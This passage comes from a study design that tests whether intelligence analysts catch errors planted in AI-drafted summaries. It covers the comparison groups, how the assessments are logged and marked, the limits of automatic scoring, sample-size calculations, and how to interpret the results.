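The colleague group reads the same summary, word for word, as the flawed-AI group, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the label. Before revealing in the debriefing that the label was false, researchers should ask the analysts who they thought had written the summary. If many in the colleague group guessed that an AI wrote it, the comparison will underestimate the label's effect.

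The no-draft group makes it possible to estimate whether AI summaries help overall. Suppose the finished assessments contain an average of one error when the summary was clean, four when it was flawed, and two when there was no summary. If a share $p$ of the summaries at work are as bad as the flawed one, the average number of errors with AI is

$$1 \times (1 - p) + 4 \times p = 1 + 3p$$

This is below two only if $p$ is less than a third. The true break-even point may be lower, because analysts who rarely see a bad summary may check less carefully than they did in the experiment.

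### Logging and marking the assessments

The software saves the summary exactly as the analyst saw it, each edit and paste with a timestamp, and the finished assessment. It also records when the analyst opened each of the 12 reports, which are separate documents. Analysts can't use other AI tools during the task.

Scoring follows the two-stage procedure described earlier. Researchers calculate the correction and propagation rates from the analyst's assessment. After submitting it, the analyst marks suspected errors in a fresh copy of the summary and gives reasons, and researchers use these responses to calculate the detection rate.

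Two markers then divide every assessment into claims and check each claim against the 12 reports. They don't know which group an assessment came from or where the errors were planted. They label each claim as supported, contradicted, missing from the reports, or the analyst's own judgement. They also check whether each assessment covers everything on a list of essential points, such as the trade ministry's dissent.

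A third person matches the markers' findings to the planted errors only after that. This person also looks for derived errors, such as a conclusion that the navy has already mined the harbour. The markers could come from inside the agencies, because the directive requires each American intelligence agency to evaluate its products against the standards.

Automatic scoring would be much cheaper, but recent evidence on situation reports is discouraging. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 AI reports on five disasters with 121 by humanitarian organisations. For one cyclone, the best AI reports covered about as many of the expected topics as the human ones. Yet across the three main disasters, AI reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. The AI had worked from social media posts, which included few of those figures.

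The usual text-similarity scores did not detect this. In the same three disasters, ROUGE-L had no clear relation to how complete a report was, and reports with higher scores on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, tended to be less complete. Matching numbers was also unreliable. Kumar checked 25 official figures that software had also found in the posts, and only four referred to the same thing in both. A program that searched an assessment for "low confidence" could also produce a false match if the phrase described a different agency's judgement.

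### How many analysts the study needs

Suppose each group has 40 analysts. In a group with the flawed summary, six errors each make 240 observations. With the same within-person correlation as in the earlier example, 0.2, the design effect is

$$1 + (6 - 1) \times 0.2 = 2$$

so the 240 observations are worth about 120 independent ones. If analysts detect half of the errors, the 95% margin of error is

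$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{120}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 percentage points. The true detection rate would probably be between 41% and 59%.

That is precise enough to distinguish analysts who catch most errors from those who catch few, but it is less useful for comparing groups. The margin of error for the difference between the flawed-AI and colleague groups would be about 13 points, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the label only if it were about 18 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect would require about 130 analysts in each group.

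Even with 40 analysts in each of four groups, the study would need 160, more than five times as many people as took part in the deepCOM experiment. Palmieri and colleagues' minimum of 30 would give a rough estimate for one group, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Splitting those 30 people among four groups would leave seven or eight in each and increase the margin to about 21 points.

Researchers who can't recruit that many analysts could have each one review two flawed summaries about different fictional countries, one with the AI label and one with the colleague label. Differences in how careful analysts are would then largely cancel out. If each analyst is equally careful both times, apart from the label's effect, 40 analysts would give a margin of about 8 points for the difference between the labels. Half the analysts should start with each label, in case the first summary makes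 them warier of the second.

The 9-point margin does not account for several things, most importantly clustering by error, since everyone in the group is given the same six errors. If results for the same error have a correlation of 0.1, the margin for how well analysts would catch other errors of this kind is about 15 points. Even with thousands of analysts, it would stay near 13 points. It would help more to write 24 errors and spread them over four versions of the summary, six in each. With the same 40 analysts, the margin would then be about 11 points, although the researchers would have to write a longer set of reports to hold that many errors.

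The correlation of 0.2 is also a guess. If it were 0.4, the 240 observations would provide only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the original margin would rise from 9 points to 11. A pilot study would give a better estimate. Analysts from the same office may also resemble each other because they had the same training, which would reduce the information further.

Results for each kind of error would be much less precise. Each analyst has only one chance to restore the dropped dissent, so the margin of error for that result is about 15 points. The study could show that analysts seldom restored this dissent, but not how often they restore dissents in general. All the figures also depend on who takes part, since volunteers with an hour and a half to spare may be more careful than colleagues working to a deadline.

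### How to read the results

No single measure would explain how the analysts worked. The table shows four invented results for the flawed-AI group. The first column is the share of the summary's text that analysts deleted or replaced, so it doesn't count the judgements they added.

| Text changed | Errors marked when asked | Errors left in the assessment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 15% | Analysts checked the summary and fixed little except the errors. |
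| 10% | 85% | 70% | Analysts could find the errors but did not look for them while writing. |
| 10% | 20% | 85% | Analysts did not check, or the errors were too hard to find. |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | Analysts rewrote the text without checking the facts. |

Few edits, high detection and few remaining errors would be good evidence that light editing is safe for summaries like these. Researchers should still check the clean-AI group for false alarms. If analysts there changed many correct source descriptions and confidence levels, analysts in both groups may have been suspicious of everything, and those given planted errors may have fixed them partly by luck.

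When analysts mark most of the errors afterwards but leave them in the assessment, training them to recognise errors would probably help little, because they can already do so. They may have run out of time or assumed that the summary was sound. The log shows whether they opened the relevant reports before submitting or only during the marking stage. A tool that prompts analysts to check could help. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), for example, explores how AI systems might show analysts how uncertain their sources and summaries are. To test such a display, the study could give a fifth group the same flawed summary with the display added.

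Low detection even when analysts are looking for errors has two different explanations. If few opened the coastguard's report at either stage, they weren't checking. If most opened it and still missed the change from low to high confidence, the error may be too subtle or the report badly laid out. If the colleague group did just as badly, the AI label is unlikely to be the cause, and the agency may have a general problem with how its analysts review drafts.

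If analysts make many edits but propagation is still high, they resemble Reviewer B in the running example, who reworded the draft without correcting anything. If the clean-AI group also changed about half of its text, the planted errors probably had little to do with the editing.

The average number of errors left in an assessment also doesn't show which analysts missed which errors. An average of three out of six could mean that half the analysts fixed everything and half fixed nothing, or that everyone fixed the source descriptions and the merged pair and missed the rest. In the first case, an agency could have a second analyst check each assessment, since the two would often differ in how carefully they read. A second check would achieve little if everyone missed the same errors, and the agency would do better to add confidence levels and dissents to the list of things reviewers must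 look up in the original reports.
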